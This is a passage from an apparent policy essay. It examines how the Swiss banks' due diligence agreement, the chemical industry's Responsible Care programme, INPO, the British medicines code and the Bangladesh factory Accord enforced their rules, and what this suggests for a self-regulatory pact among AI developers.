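Suppose a bank opens accounts for 30 companies that have no staff or offices, and never finds out who owns their money. Its audit firm is the most likely to notice, when it checks a sample of new customers. The auditors choose the sample at random but take into account where the risks are greatest. They must examine at least half of it themselves, and the bank's internal auditors may do the rest. The audit firm reports serious breaches to both the board and FINMA, the state regulator.

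A case can also start with a report from FINMA or another Swiss authority, a press article, or a confession by the bank. The association's rules for investigations exclude complaints from private individuals, but the board accepts them anyway if they contain concrete evidence (Delaloye 2026, *Case law from the first half of 2025*). This suggests that the board is not eager to protect the association's funders.

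A breach counts as minor if the bank learned who the owners were but filled in the forms badly. The auditors give the bank up to six months to correct the files, and the board hears of the breach only if the bank misses the deadline. The 2008 version of the agreement allowed the board to reprimand a bank for a minor breach, but since 2016 the board has had to close such cases without a sanction. Breaches involving up to 25,000 francs normally count as minor too, but the board has ruled that a small sum does not excuse a bank that cannot say for certain who its customer is.

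The case of the 30 companies is not minor, so it goes to an investigator, a lawyer whom the association appoints. The bank cannot invoke bank secrecy, and the board can fine it for refusing to cooperate. If the bank and the investigator disagree about what the investigator may demand, the chairman of the board decides. The investigator then recommends a penalty or closing the case, but the board can gather more evidence and reach its own view, according to cdbf.ch's *Supervisory Board case law 2017-2021*.

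The board can fine a bank up to 10 million francs. In setting the amount, it considers how serious the breach was, how far the bank was to blame, and how wealthy the bank is, measured mainly by its equity (what it owns minus what it owes). Large sums in the accounts and poor internal organisation increase the fine. A bank that reports itself unprompted, admits the breach and repairs the damage pays less. Until 2020 the board gave no such discount, because a 2009 arbitration award had prevented it.

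A bank with a simple case can ask for a shortened procedure, which skips the investigation. The Swiss Bankers Association's 2016 text introduced this option, and the 2020 text clarified the requirements. The bank reports itself and hands over all the documents with an auditor's report, and the board goes straight to the penalty. The board gives reasons only if the bank asks and pays extra for them. Few banks managed this at first because their applications were badly documented, but by 2021 the board decided 30% of its cases this way, each in under six months.

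An ordinary case can take far longer. In December 2018, the chairman ruled on a dispute about widening the investigation in case 491, but the board did not decide the case until June 2021. The pandemic had disrupted the board's meetings, but the case took at least two and a half years, compared with an average of 39 days for the Memphis cotton merchants.

The fine goes to the association, which uses it to cover any shortfall in the system's costs and, by tradition, gives the rest to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The bank also pays for the investigation and the hearing. The board sets these costs by the amount of work, not by the size of the fine, and can charge them even when it closes a case without a penalty.

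If a bank does not pay the penalty, the dispute goes to arbitration. The association and the bank each name an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The bank cannot block the tribunal by doing nothing, because after 30 days the association can ask a court in Basel to name the missing arbitrator. The tribunal decides afresh whether the bank broke the rules and what it owes.

### The record from 2005 to 2021

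Three successive reports cover May 2005 to December 2021. The earlier figures in the table come from Friedli and Eichenberger, in *Praxis der Aufsichtskommission zur Sorgfaltspflicht der Banken*, and the latest from Eichenberger. The reports do not give a total for the fines, so the table gives limits on the total, calculated from the number of fines above 100,000 francs and the largest fine.

| | May 2005–2010 | 2011–2016 | 2017–2021 |
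|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that investigators dropped or declined | 37 | 3 | 2 |
| Decisions by the board | 118 | 54 | 44 |
| Decisions against the bank | 113 | 52 | 37 |
| Fines of 100,000 francs or more | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| Largest fine (francs) | 100,000 or more | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total fines (francs) | at least 1.8 million | 3.1–25 million | 2.3–16.3 million |
| Cases that went to arbitration | 2 | 1 | 0 |

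For 2017 to 2021, the lower limit assumes one fine of 1 million francs and 13 of exactly 100,000. The upper limit assumes that all 14 large fines were 1 million and the other 23 were just under 100,000. Eichenberger reports 52 decisions in the previous period, not 54, probably because he mistakenly used the number of decisions against banks.

The board found against the banks that fund it in 96% of its decisions in the first two periods and 84% in the third. All 37 banks fined from 2017 to 2021 accepted the result without going to arbitration. In the one arbitration of the previous period, the tribunal upheld two of the four disputed breaches. The bank in that case also argued that the fine was really a criminal penalty and that it should have had the rights of a criminal defendant. The board and the tribunal both disagreed because the system of fines rested on private law.

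The number of decisions against banks fell from about 20 a year to fewer than 9 after 2010. Membership also fell, but by much less. The board ruled against about 5.5 banks a year for every 100 members in the first period, and just under three in each of the later periods.

Friedli and Eichenberger thought one reason for the drop in cases must be the 2008 change that let auditors settle minor breaches without telling the board. The number of larger fines supports this. The board imposed about 3.2 larger fines a year in the first period, 3.7 in the second and 2.8 in the third. If the banks had become more careful, one would expect serious cases to have fallen too. But nobody reported to the board how many minor breaches the auditors had settled, so one cannot tell from the drop in cases whether the banks made fewer mistakes.

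From 2017 to 2021 the board often found more than ten breaches in a single case, and in three cases it found more than 100. That many breaches may mean a bank's staff had routinely skipped a check, possibly for years before anyone reported it.

In the eleven years from 2011, the board never imposed a fine above a tenth of the maximum the rules allowed. Even at the upper limit in the table, the members together paid about 3.3 million francs a year from 2017 to 2021, or 12,500 francs per member, which an AI developer would hardly notice.

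Whether a fine deters a bank depends on how much the bank gains from the breach. Suppose a bank ignores its doubts about a customer with 200 million francs and earns 1% a year on the account, or 10 million francs over five years. A fine of 1 million would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 10 million would only cancel the gain, so the bank would still expect to profit if it had any chance of escaping detection. But a fine of 100,000 francs would be a serious threat to a small bank that neglected paperwork on ordinary accounts, where it might save only a few thousand francs.

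### Decisions against the banks' wishes

In case 498, decided in March 2019, an employee who looked after customers had broken the rules, and his conduct may also have been criminal. The bank argued that it had chosen, trained and supervised him carefully and could not reasonably have stopped him. The board rejected this argument, which would be a defence in many areas of law, because the agreement makes banks responsible for everything their employees do, even when the bank is not at fault.

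The bank had also been through proceedings with FINMA and wanted the board to take their costs into account. The board must consider penalties from other authorities, but it ruled that procedural costs were not a penalty. It has taken the same view of compensation that a bank pays to victims and of profits that FINMA confiscates.

The strict rule the board applied in case 498 suits a safety pact because a bank that pays whenever its staff fail has a reason to supervise them as well as it can. If a careful hiring policy were an excuse, a bank could blame each breach on a rogue employee, and the board would have to judge how well the bank had supervised him.

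The board has also contradicted the association that appoints it. The association publishes a commentary on the agreement, and banks rely on it. In case 504, the board decided that the commentary was wrong about when a bank needs a particular form for charitable foundations. It found that the bank had broken the rules but did not fine it, because the bank had followed the commentary. Banks that read the decision can no longer use that excuse.

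Other banks tried bolder defences. One argued that it could not have worked out who owned the money because the customer's documents were too complicated, and that the other banks involved also had duties to investigate. Friedli and Eichenberger wrote that the board readily said so when a bank's argument showed an odd understanding of the rules.

The board would probably have accepted more of these arguments if it were merely protecting the industry, but its members are still close to banking. Until 2008, every member had to be independent. The banks then changed the rule to require only a majority to be independent, so that people still working in banking could serve. The Swiss Bankers Association's web page *Combating money laundering* lists six members, three of whom have held senior legal posts at Swiss banks, one of them at Credit Suisse. People with this background know where a bank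 might hide a breach, but they may find it hard to regard ordinary banking practice as a serious offence.

### What the wording let through

The board can enforce only what the banks agreed to. In late 2024, it ruled on a bank that had paid a customer a six-figure sum in cash, although the bank had noted in its own file that the money was undeclared and probably came from crime. The board considered whether this was active assistance in tax evasion and said that punishing such conduct would fit the purpose of the rule. But the rule covers misleading documents, and a cash payment is not a document, so the board decided that the "narrow wording" did not cover it. It added only that the bank's conduct was incompatible with the Swiss policy of accepting only clean money.

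Delaloye found this puzzling because the same set of decisions called breaches serious when they damage the reputation of the Swiss financial centre. Her criticism of the outcome is fair, but if the board extended the contract to cover whatever it disliked, members would have good reason to challenge its fines. The banks are more to blame than the board, because they wrote the rule narrowly and the board applied it as written.

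In Case 510, a bank reported that its Swiss subsidiary, an asset manager, had broken the agreement. The subsidiary had never signed it, so the board had no power over the subsidiary. The board also could not fine the parent for what the subsidiary had done, so it closed the case. The agreement forbids banks to use group companies to get around its rules, but a bank that reports the problem itself probably did not set up the subsidiary for that purpose. An AI pact would need to cover every company in a developer's group, or the developer could train a model in a group company that had not signed.

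The board has also stopped punishing one practice that the agreement still prohibits. A bank may delegate the identity check when a customer opens an account online, but not when the customer opens it by post. The board decided that this distinction was out of date. Until the Swiss Bankers Association revises the text, the board will record such breaches without fining anyone, according to Delaloye. This is sensible, but it means that the board had to correct a rule the members had been slow to change. The association normally revises the agreement every five years, according to its *Commentary on the Agreement on the Swiss banks' code of conduct* (2016), and it does not expect the next version before January 2027.

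### What anonymity hides

The published decisions give a case number, a date and the point of law, but they do not name the bank. The summaries seldom include how much it paid. In case 498, for instance, a reader can learn why the bank lost but not how much money passed through the accounts or whether the bank had offended before. Private individuals who report a bank do not learn the outcome of their complaint.

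This almost removes R, the loss of reputation, from the deterrence condition. Even a bank that refuses to pay avoids the publicity that the New York diamond dealers used against defaulters, because the Swiss arbitrators must also keep their cases confidential. However, the board informs the regulator, FINMA, of its decisions. A bank that needs a licence has a good reason not to let FINMA see it fighting over 100,000 francs, which may be why so few banks do.

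Secrecy probably encourages banks to confess. If every report were made public, a bank that found its own breach might prefer to correct it quietly and hope the auditors missed it. Bank secrecy also protects customers, whose names could emerge from a detailed account. Neither reason requires the board to hide the size of each fine, since a list of fines without names would reveal nothing about any customer.

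The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the board treats large and small banks alike. The board sets fines partly by a bank's wealth, so a big bank should pay much more than a small one for the same breach. But no bank paid more than 1 million francs from 2011 to 2021. If the board fined Credit Suisse in those years, the penalty was at most about one forty-thousandth of the bank's equity, which exceeded 40 billion francs in 2018. If the board did not fine Credit Suisse, it missed or excused failures that the state regulator thought serious enough to announce publicly.

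### The failures at Credit Suisse

In September 2018, FINMA announced that Credit Suisse had broken its duties to prevent money laundering. One set of failures concerned suspected corruption at FIFA and at the state oil companies of Brazil and Venezuela, Petrobras and PDVSA. The bank had not adequately identified customers and beneficial owners, recognised and investigated high-risk relationships, or kept records. Identifying customers and beneficial owners were the main duties the bank had accepted in 1977, after its own scandal.

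FINMA's other case concerned a politically exposed customer, meaning someone with an important public role or close ties to such a person. The employee who managed the relationship repeatedly broke the bank's rules over several years. The bank rewarded him with high pay and good appraisals instead of disciplining him promptly.

FINMA has no power to fine a bank. It ordered Credit Suisse to improve its controls and appointed an outsider to check that it did. The agreement's private board can demand up to 10 million francs, so it adds a financial penalty that the state regulator lacks. That maximum is 20 times the 500,000 francs that Eichenberger gives as the highest fine under the money laundering and financial supervision laws, though those laws also provide for prison. But FINMA named Credit Suisse and described what it had done wrong, and the bank had to answer for it in public. The board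 may have fined the bank over the same events, but outsiders can't tell because its decisions are anonymous.

The agreement's record on tax evasion looks no better. In May 2014, Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in the United States to helping American customers evade tax and agreed to pay about $2.6 billion. Between 2011 and 2016, the board ruled against banks in nine cases for helping to mislead authorities, and no fine exceeded 1 million francs. The comparison is not quite fair, because American law forbade far more than the agreement did, but it suggests that the banks had chosen to prohibit only a small part of the problem.

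Without the agreement, Swiss banks might have gone on taking money from unknown owners for longer than they did. But the Credit Suisse cases show that a bank could belong to the pact for four decades and still repeatedly fail at its central duties. Similar worries had come up by 1987, when members of the Swiss parliament asked whether the authorities and the pact's judges had looked into press reports about money that Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, held in Swiss banks.

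### Good conduct or weak detection

Fewer than nine decisions a year for some 260 to 300 banks could mean that the banks mostly comply with the agreement. They have staff who check customers, auditors who look for gaps, and a regulator that can withdraw their licences. Missing forms are also easy to find, so a bank that fails to complete them should expect to be caught. Most large banks probably identify most of their customers correctly.

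But the audits are much better at finding a widespread bad habit than a single dangerous customer. Suppose a bank opens 10,000 accounts in a year and its auditors check 100 at random. If 1% of the files have a serious fault, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the only fault is in the file of one corrupt official, the chance of finding it is 1%. The auditors improve these odds by concentrating on risky accounts, but this helps only if the bank has recognised the official as a risk. Failure to recognise risky customers was one of the things that went wrong at Credit Suisse.

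The audit's sample also consists of new customers, so it would not normally re-examine a relationship that was harmless when it began but became suspicious ten years later. Yet more than two thirds of the decisions from 2017 to 2021 involved a bank that had failed to repeat its checks on an existing customer. Self-reports, other audits or FINMA may have revealed those cases, in which case the pact depends on sources besides its own sample.

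The board cannot punish a breach after five years, and since 2016 that period has started earlier for failures to identify a customer or owner. It now begins on the day of the breach, whereas under the 2008 version of the agreement it began only when the bank corrected the failure or closed the account. If a bank opened an account in March 2016 without establishing the owner, and an auditor discovered this in 2022, the board could have fined the bank under the old rule, but under the new one the time limit would have expired in March 2021. The board could still punish the bank for later failing to repeat the checks, but only if that failure was intentional. Eichenberger attributes the recent fall in cases about opening accounts largely to this change.

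The new time limit also favours a bank that hides a breach well over one whose breach comes out early. It may have mattered for Credit Suisse, since most of the failures FINMA described in 2018 dated from before 2014. A bank can waive the time limit in return for a lower fine, but a bank that expects to escape punishment has little reason to.

Banks did tighten other parts of the agreement. The 2020 version cut the time for supplying missing documents from 90 days to 30 and lowered the threshold for checking cash transactions from 25,000 francs to 15,000. These changes mostly followed a review of Switzerland by the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. Outside pressure seems to explain much of the tightening, though the association still had to write the rules.

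Differences in conduct also don't easily explain the variation in the numbers. From 2017 to 2021, only two banks reported themselves to the board from French-speaking Switzerland, which includes Geneva, one of the country's main centres for managing foreign wealth. Eichenberger calls the reasons for the decline unclear. Banks there may have become unusually careful, or less willing to report themselves.

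Cases of capital flight are rarer still. The board punished active assistance just once in 30 years, when a bank arranged a swap to help a foreign customer get round his country's currency controls. The customer paid cash abroad to another of the bank's customers, who transferred money to him from a Swiss account. No money crossed the border, so border guards would have found nothing. An auditor looking at one of the Swiss accounts would have seen an ordinary transfer between two customers.

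The board has uncovered other well-hidden schemes, which is some evidence that it can detect violations. In one, an employee helped a foreign customer disguise the source of his money by opening an account in a Swiss customer's name. The employee withdrew cash from the foreigner's account, deposited it in the new one, and then sent it to the people the foreigner wanted to pay and to the foreigner's own account at home. In another case, a customer kept his valuables in a bank director's personal safe-deposit box. These cases don't show how many schemes went undetected.

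Outsiders could estimate how often banks break the rules if the auditors published how many files they examined each year, how many contained a breach and how many of those breaches they treated as minor. A low rate in a large sample would be good evidence that banks keep their promises about paperwork, but outsiders could learn little from it about a rare customer whose file looks perfect.

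## Whether other industry codes changed behaviour

Outsiders cannot tell how well Swiss banks keep their agreement, because the published decisions cover only detected breaches. The chemical industry is easier to study. US law requires its factories to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners follow the industry's code, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Codes for nuclear power, medicines and clothing factories have had stronger penalties, though nobody has measured their effects as closely. For all four industries, we need to ask who judged the members, what an offender could lose, how often penalties were imposed and whether conduct improved.

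### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

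The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could count a plan to use less office paper as compliance. Each company judged its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but after a decade it had never expelled one.

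In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the business professors King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. From 1987 to 1996, they followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each pound of chemicals released by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and rated a factory as better if it emitted less than that and worse if it emitted more. This let them compare a small paint factory with a large fertiliser plant.

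Members were dirtier than non-members by this measure, and they improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have made a large reduction and still have improved less than non-members.

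The evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test relied on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

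A code without sanctions can attract poor performers because they have the most to gain from looking responsible. Suppose membership costs $3 million and halves a company's losses from lawsuits and protests. A dirty company that expects to lose $20 million would save $10 million, so it joins, while a clean one that expects to lose $2 million would save only $1 million and stays out. If the association expelled members that did not clean up, the dirty company would have to spend money on its factories to keep this saving.

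This effect, which economists call adverse selection, explains only part of the result. The trade association dates from 1872, and most of the companies in Responsible Care in 1990 must have belonged to it before the code existed, so they cannot have joined to hide behind the code. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than non-members, but so were those that left, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join.

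The programme does seem to have protected its members' reputations. An accident at one chemical company can also hurt its rivals, because investors and the public expect trouble for the whole industry. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* reports that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the companies set up their self-regulatory body. Together with the pollution results, this supports the sceptics' charge that a pact can make companies look better without changing what they do.

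The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of Responsible Care from the kind of company that joined it, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join but, they assumed, did not itself affect accidents. With this method, they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

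That assumption is open to doubt, because a company under pressure over pollution may become more careful about everything. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Even so, they valued the avoided losses at $180 million a year. Companies may have followed the safety advice more readily than the pollution advice because an explosion destroys their own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

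The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later tried to answer its critics. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, it required every member to be certified by an outside auditor.

If self-assessment had been the main weakness, the auditors should have improved the results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same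 for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

A likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's procedures, not its emissions. A company can have a well-documented system for setting pollution targets and still set easy targets. The White House Accord leaves a similar gap, since its auditors need only check that a developer's controls work as the developer intended.

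The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. Members' emissions also fell in the 1990s. Without figures for non-members, a reader cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the recent reduction.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

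The nuclear industry gave its private inspectors far more influence. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as well as follow stricter government rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

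The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Each utility therefore had a strong financial reason to care how the others ran their plants. Utilities also had little reason to hide good practice from one another, since regulation limited competition between them.

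The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which looked for lessons for offshore drilling after the 2010 disaster, reported that INPO was then inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and then took up to two more weeks to write and review its findings.

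INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president read them out privately to the chief executives of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

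This is harsher than it may sound, because the people in the room could judge whether an excuse was plausible and all stood to lose from an accident at the plant. They could also lend staff to a struggling utility. Managers of a badly run chemical plant faced nothing comparable, because their association relied on the company's own assessment.

A poor grade also made insurance more expensive. The utilities insure damage to their own plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged less for sites with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to tell the insurer at once and show how it would replace the inspections. No utility had ever tried to leave, but the oil spill commission expected that the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending the cover of any that did. Leaving INPO would therefore have been much more expensive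 than leaving Responsible Care. Nuclear Electric is the nearest real example of the mutual insurer that Dattani and his co-authors proposed for AI developers.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could do still more, since it makes its own inspections and can close a reactor. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them when it found serious problems at a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because a utility that defied its peers would have to deal with the regulator next.

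Peer pressure failed for years at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors confidentially reported widespread safety problems, including staff asleep at work, to the owner, Philadelphia Electric. The managers did not fix the problems, and the plant kept running until the NRC closed it in March 1987. INPO then helped to force out the company's leaders in 1988. If an AI pact's inspectors found something as serious, they would need the right to tell someone who could stop the developer.

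US nuclear plants have improved greatly since Three Mile Island. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility with a reactor belonged to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they can in the chemical industry.

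The NRC imposed many new requirements after 1979, and operators gained experience. In the late 1990s, companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from less capable owners. Owners also had a reason to run their reactors well even without INPO, because an idle reactor earns nothing. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative said that the utilities' staff "deserve the bulk of the credit" and named INPO as one of several organisations that had helped.

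INPO's work is also hard to separate from the regulator's. The two organisations together prepared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's formal account of its nuclear safety to other governments. The evidence suggests that peer inspection, insurance and a strict regulator worked well together, but it does not show that INPO would have worked without the insurance and the regulator.

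The combination also missed some problems. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the coolant. The damage had grown for years while INPO and the NRC both inspected the plant. In 2010, the NRC launched 14 special inspections after troubling events or equipment and security problems, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group that has long criticised the industry. That was about one inspection for every seven of the 104 reactors in operation.

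INPO sets standards but leaves political lobbying to a different organisation, another advantage that a pact's founders can copy. In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute did both. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The commission blamed the institute's role as the industry's main lobbyist for this. The trade body behind Responsible Care also lobbies, and a standards body for AI would face the same conflict if its founders used it to oppose legislation.

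### The British medicines code

British drug companies follow a code that restricts how they promote prescription medicines. For instance, they may not advertise these medicines to the public or make misleading claims about them to doctors. Their trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), owns the code. Since 1993, a separate body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), has judged complaints that companies have broken it.

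Anyone can complain, even anonymously. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, a member of staff first decides whether there is a case to answer, and at least two others then rule on it. Either side can appeal to a board chaired by a senior lawyer. The board includes drug company executives, but independent members must outnumber them in every case. The ABPI appoints the members, though it consults the state medicines regulator about the independent ones.

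A company that loses must promise in writing to stop the conduct and must pay a charge based on how many points it lost. For the worst breaches, which fall under Clause 2, the PMCPA also places advertisements about the case in the medical press, and the company shares the cost. The appeal board can send auditors into the company, make it publish a correction, or reprimand it in public. As a last resort, the appeal board can report the company to the ABPI's board, which may suspend or expel it.

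The PMCPA counts cases by the year it received the complaint. The figures for 2025 are incomplete because 28 cases were still open in May 2026.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases taken up | 107 | 130 | 119 | 100 |
| Cases with at least one breach | 79 | 85 | 69 | 54 |
| Cases with a Clause 2 breach | 16 | 14 | 16 | 3 |
| Audits ordered | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Public reprimands | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
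| Reports to the ABPI's board | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not suggest that the PMCPA protects the companies that fund it. It ruled against 31 companies over complaints from 2024, including AstraZeneca, GSK and Pfizer. All three had broken Clause 2. The PMCPA publishes a report of every completed case, naming the company, and since 2024 these reports have included the full complaint and the company's full reply. Readers can therefore check its reasoning, which they can seldom do with the anonymous Swiss decisions.

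The system works partly because people outside the company can see the breaches. Of the 100 cases taken up from 2025, 61 came from people who described themselves as health professionals, the audience for most of the advertising. Nine came from rival companies and four from companies that reported themselves. A doctor who receives a misleading leaflet can send it to the PMCPA, but outsiders receive no such evidence when an AI developer skips a safety test.

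Whether the code improves conduct is much less clear. The share of cases with a breach fell from 74% for complaints made in 2022 to 58% for those made in 2024. Companies may have behaved better, but people may also have made weaker complaints. The number of cases depends on who complains and which complaints the staff accept. There is also no group of similar companies outside the code to compare with.

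The PMCPA has also been slow to rule on complaints. Those received in 2024 most often took 48 to 56 weeks to complete, and those from 2025 took 32 to 40, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. By the time the PMCPA rules, an advertising campaign may have ended and had its effect. With similar delays, an AI developer might already have released a model's successor before a ruling on the original.

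The PMCPA can also temporarily suspend enforcement of a rule. According to ABPI's *Package deals in the pharmaceutical industry and Disclosure UK data*, the PMCPA will not judge complaints about the disclosure of certain payments made between its new guidance and the end of June 2027. These are payments in "package deals", where a company supplies a medicine together with a related service. The delay is reasonable because the companies needed time to adapt. But the ABPI also noted that its code, not the law, required disclosure, which is why a private body could grant the delay.

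The most severe recent penalty was the ABPI's two-year suspension of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda and Wegovy, in March 2023. The company had paid for training courses on weight management for British pharmacists, which a training firm advertised on LinkedIn without making Novo Nordisk's role clear. The PMCPA treated this as large-scale disguised promotion of Saxenda. The ABPI had suspended or expelled a member only seven times in the previous 40 years.

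The suspension showed that a trade association would act against one of the world's leading drug companies. It also showed that membership can be worth little. Novo Nordisk lost its say in the association and got a lot of bad press, but it could still sell medicines. In September 2023, six months into the suspension, it launched Wegovy in Britain and became the most valuable listed company in Europe. In terms of the deterrence condition, the value of membership was tiny compared with what a successful weight-loss drug could earn.

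Novo Nordisk continued to answer to the PMCPA during its suspension, which a member with nothing to fear might have refused to do. If a company rejects the PMCPA's authority, the PMCPA passes the complaint to the state medicines regulator, which can prosecute illegal advertising. Companies may therefore accept the PMCPA's authority because facing the regulator would be worse. Novo Nordisk was still among the companies that broke Clause 2 in cases from 2024, so the suspension did not end serious findings against it.

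### The Bangladesh factory safety Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for Western brands. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Auditors working under a voluntary industry code had visited at least two of the factories inside without raising the alarm. Their checks did not cover the building's structure.

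Within weeks, clothing brands including H&M, Inditex and Primark signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions, led by two international federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. It ran for five years.

Unlike the other three codes, the Bangladesh Accord was a contract with trade unions, which represented the workers at risk. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair. An independent chief inspector sent engineers into the factories and published their reports, which named each factory. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from it. Losing those buyers was a severe threat to a supplier,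 much as losing access to bourses around the world was to a diamond dealer.

The brands also had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs, and to agree prices or loans that made the work affordable. If the unions thought a brand had failed to do this, they could complain to the steering committee and then take the brand to binding arbitration, without needing the other brands to agree.

The unions used this power twice. In 2016, they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, arguing that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor helped them pay for the repairs. The brands replied that the unions had brought the cases too early, but the tribunal let the cases proceed. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories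 and $300,000 was for a union fund to support workers. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018.

The second settlement came to at most about $13,000 a factory, which would not pay for much structural work. Its main value was as a warning to the other brands. That warning was weaker than it could have been because the tribunal did not disclose which two brands had settled, so their customers never found out.

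The factories changed their conduct a good deal. By the end of the first agreement in 2018, they had fixed about 85% of the hazards that the engineers had found at the start, though most still had some repairs to finish. They had put in fire doors, strengthened columns and removed locks from exits. No garment factory collapse in Bangladesh has since come close to the scale of Rana Plaza.

The Bangladesh Accord's inspectors looked only for the dangers that the agreement named. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed 13 people. The inspections had not included boilers. Like the Swiss banks' rule on tax evasion, the Accord left out something that its purpose plainly included.

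It is harder to say that the arbitration clause caused the repairs. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories and cut off those that would not make repairs, but unions were not parties to it and could not take its members to arbitration. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

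The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since each group counted its own hazards and the Alliance covered far fewer factories. But the Alliance's result suggests that the threat of losing orders caused much of the improvement. Factories that supplied neither group came under a government programme and made much slower progress, partly because they were often smaller and poorer. The unions' right to sue may still have mattered indirectly, because companies in the Alliance knew that critics would compare their results with the Bangladesh Accord's.

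The brands also had an advantage that AI developers would lack, because enforcing the agreement mainly meant demanding changes from factory owners, who were responsible for most of the repairs. A developer that enforced a strict testing rule would have to slow down its own product.

### What the four cases can show

| Code | Who judged | What an offender could lose | How often it happened | What happened to conduct |
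|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The companies themselves, with outside auditors from 2005 | Membership of the trade association | No expulsions in the first decade | Pollution fell no faster than at non-members; accidents probably fell |
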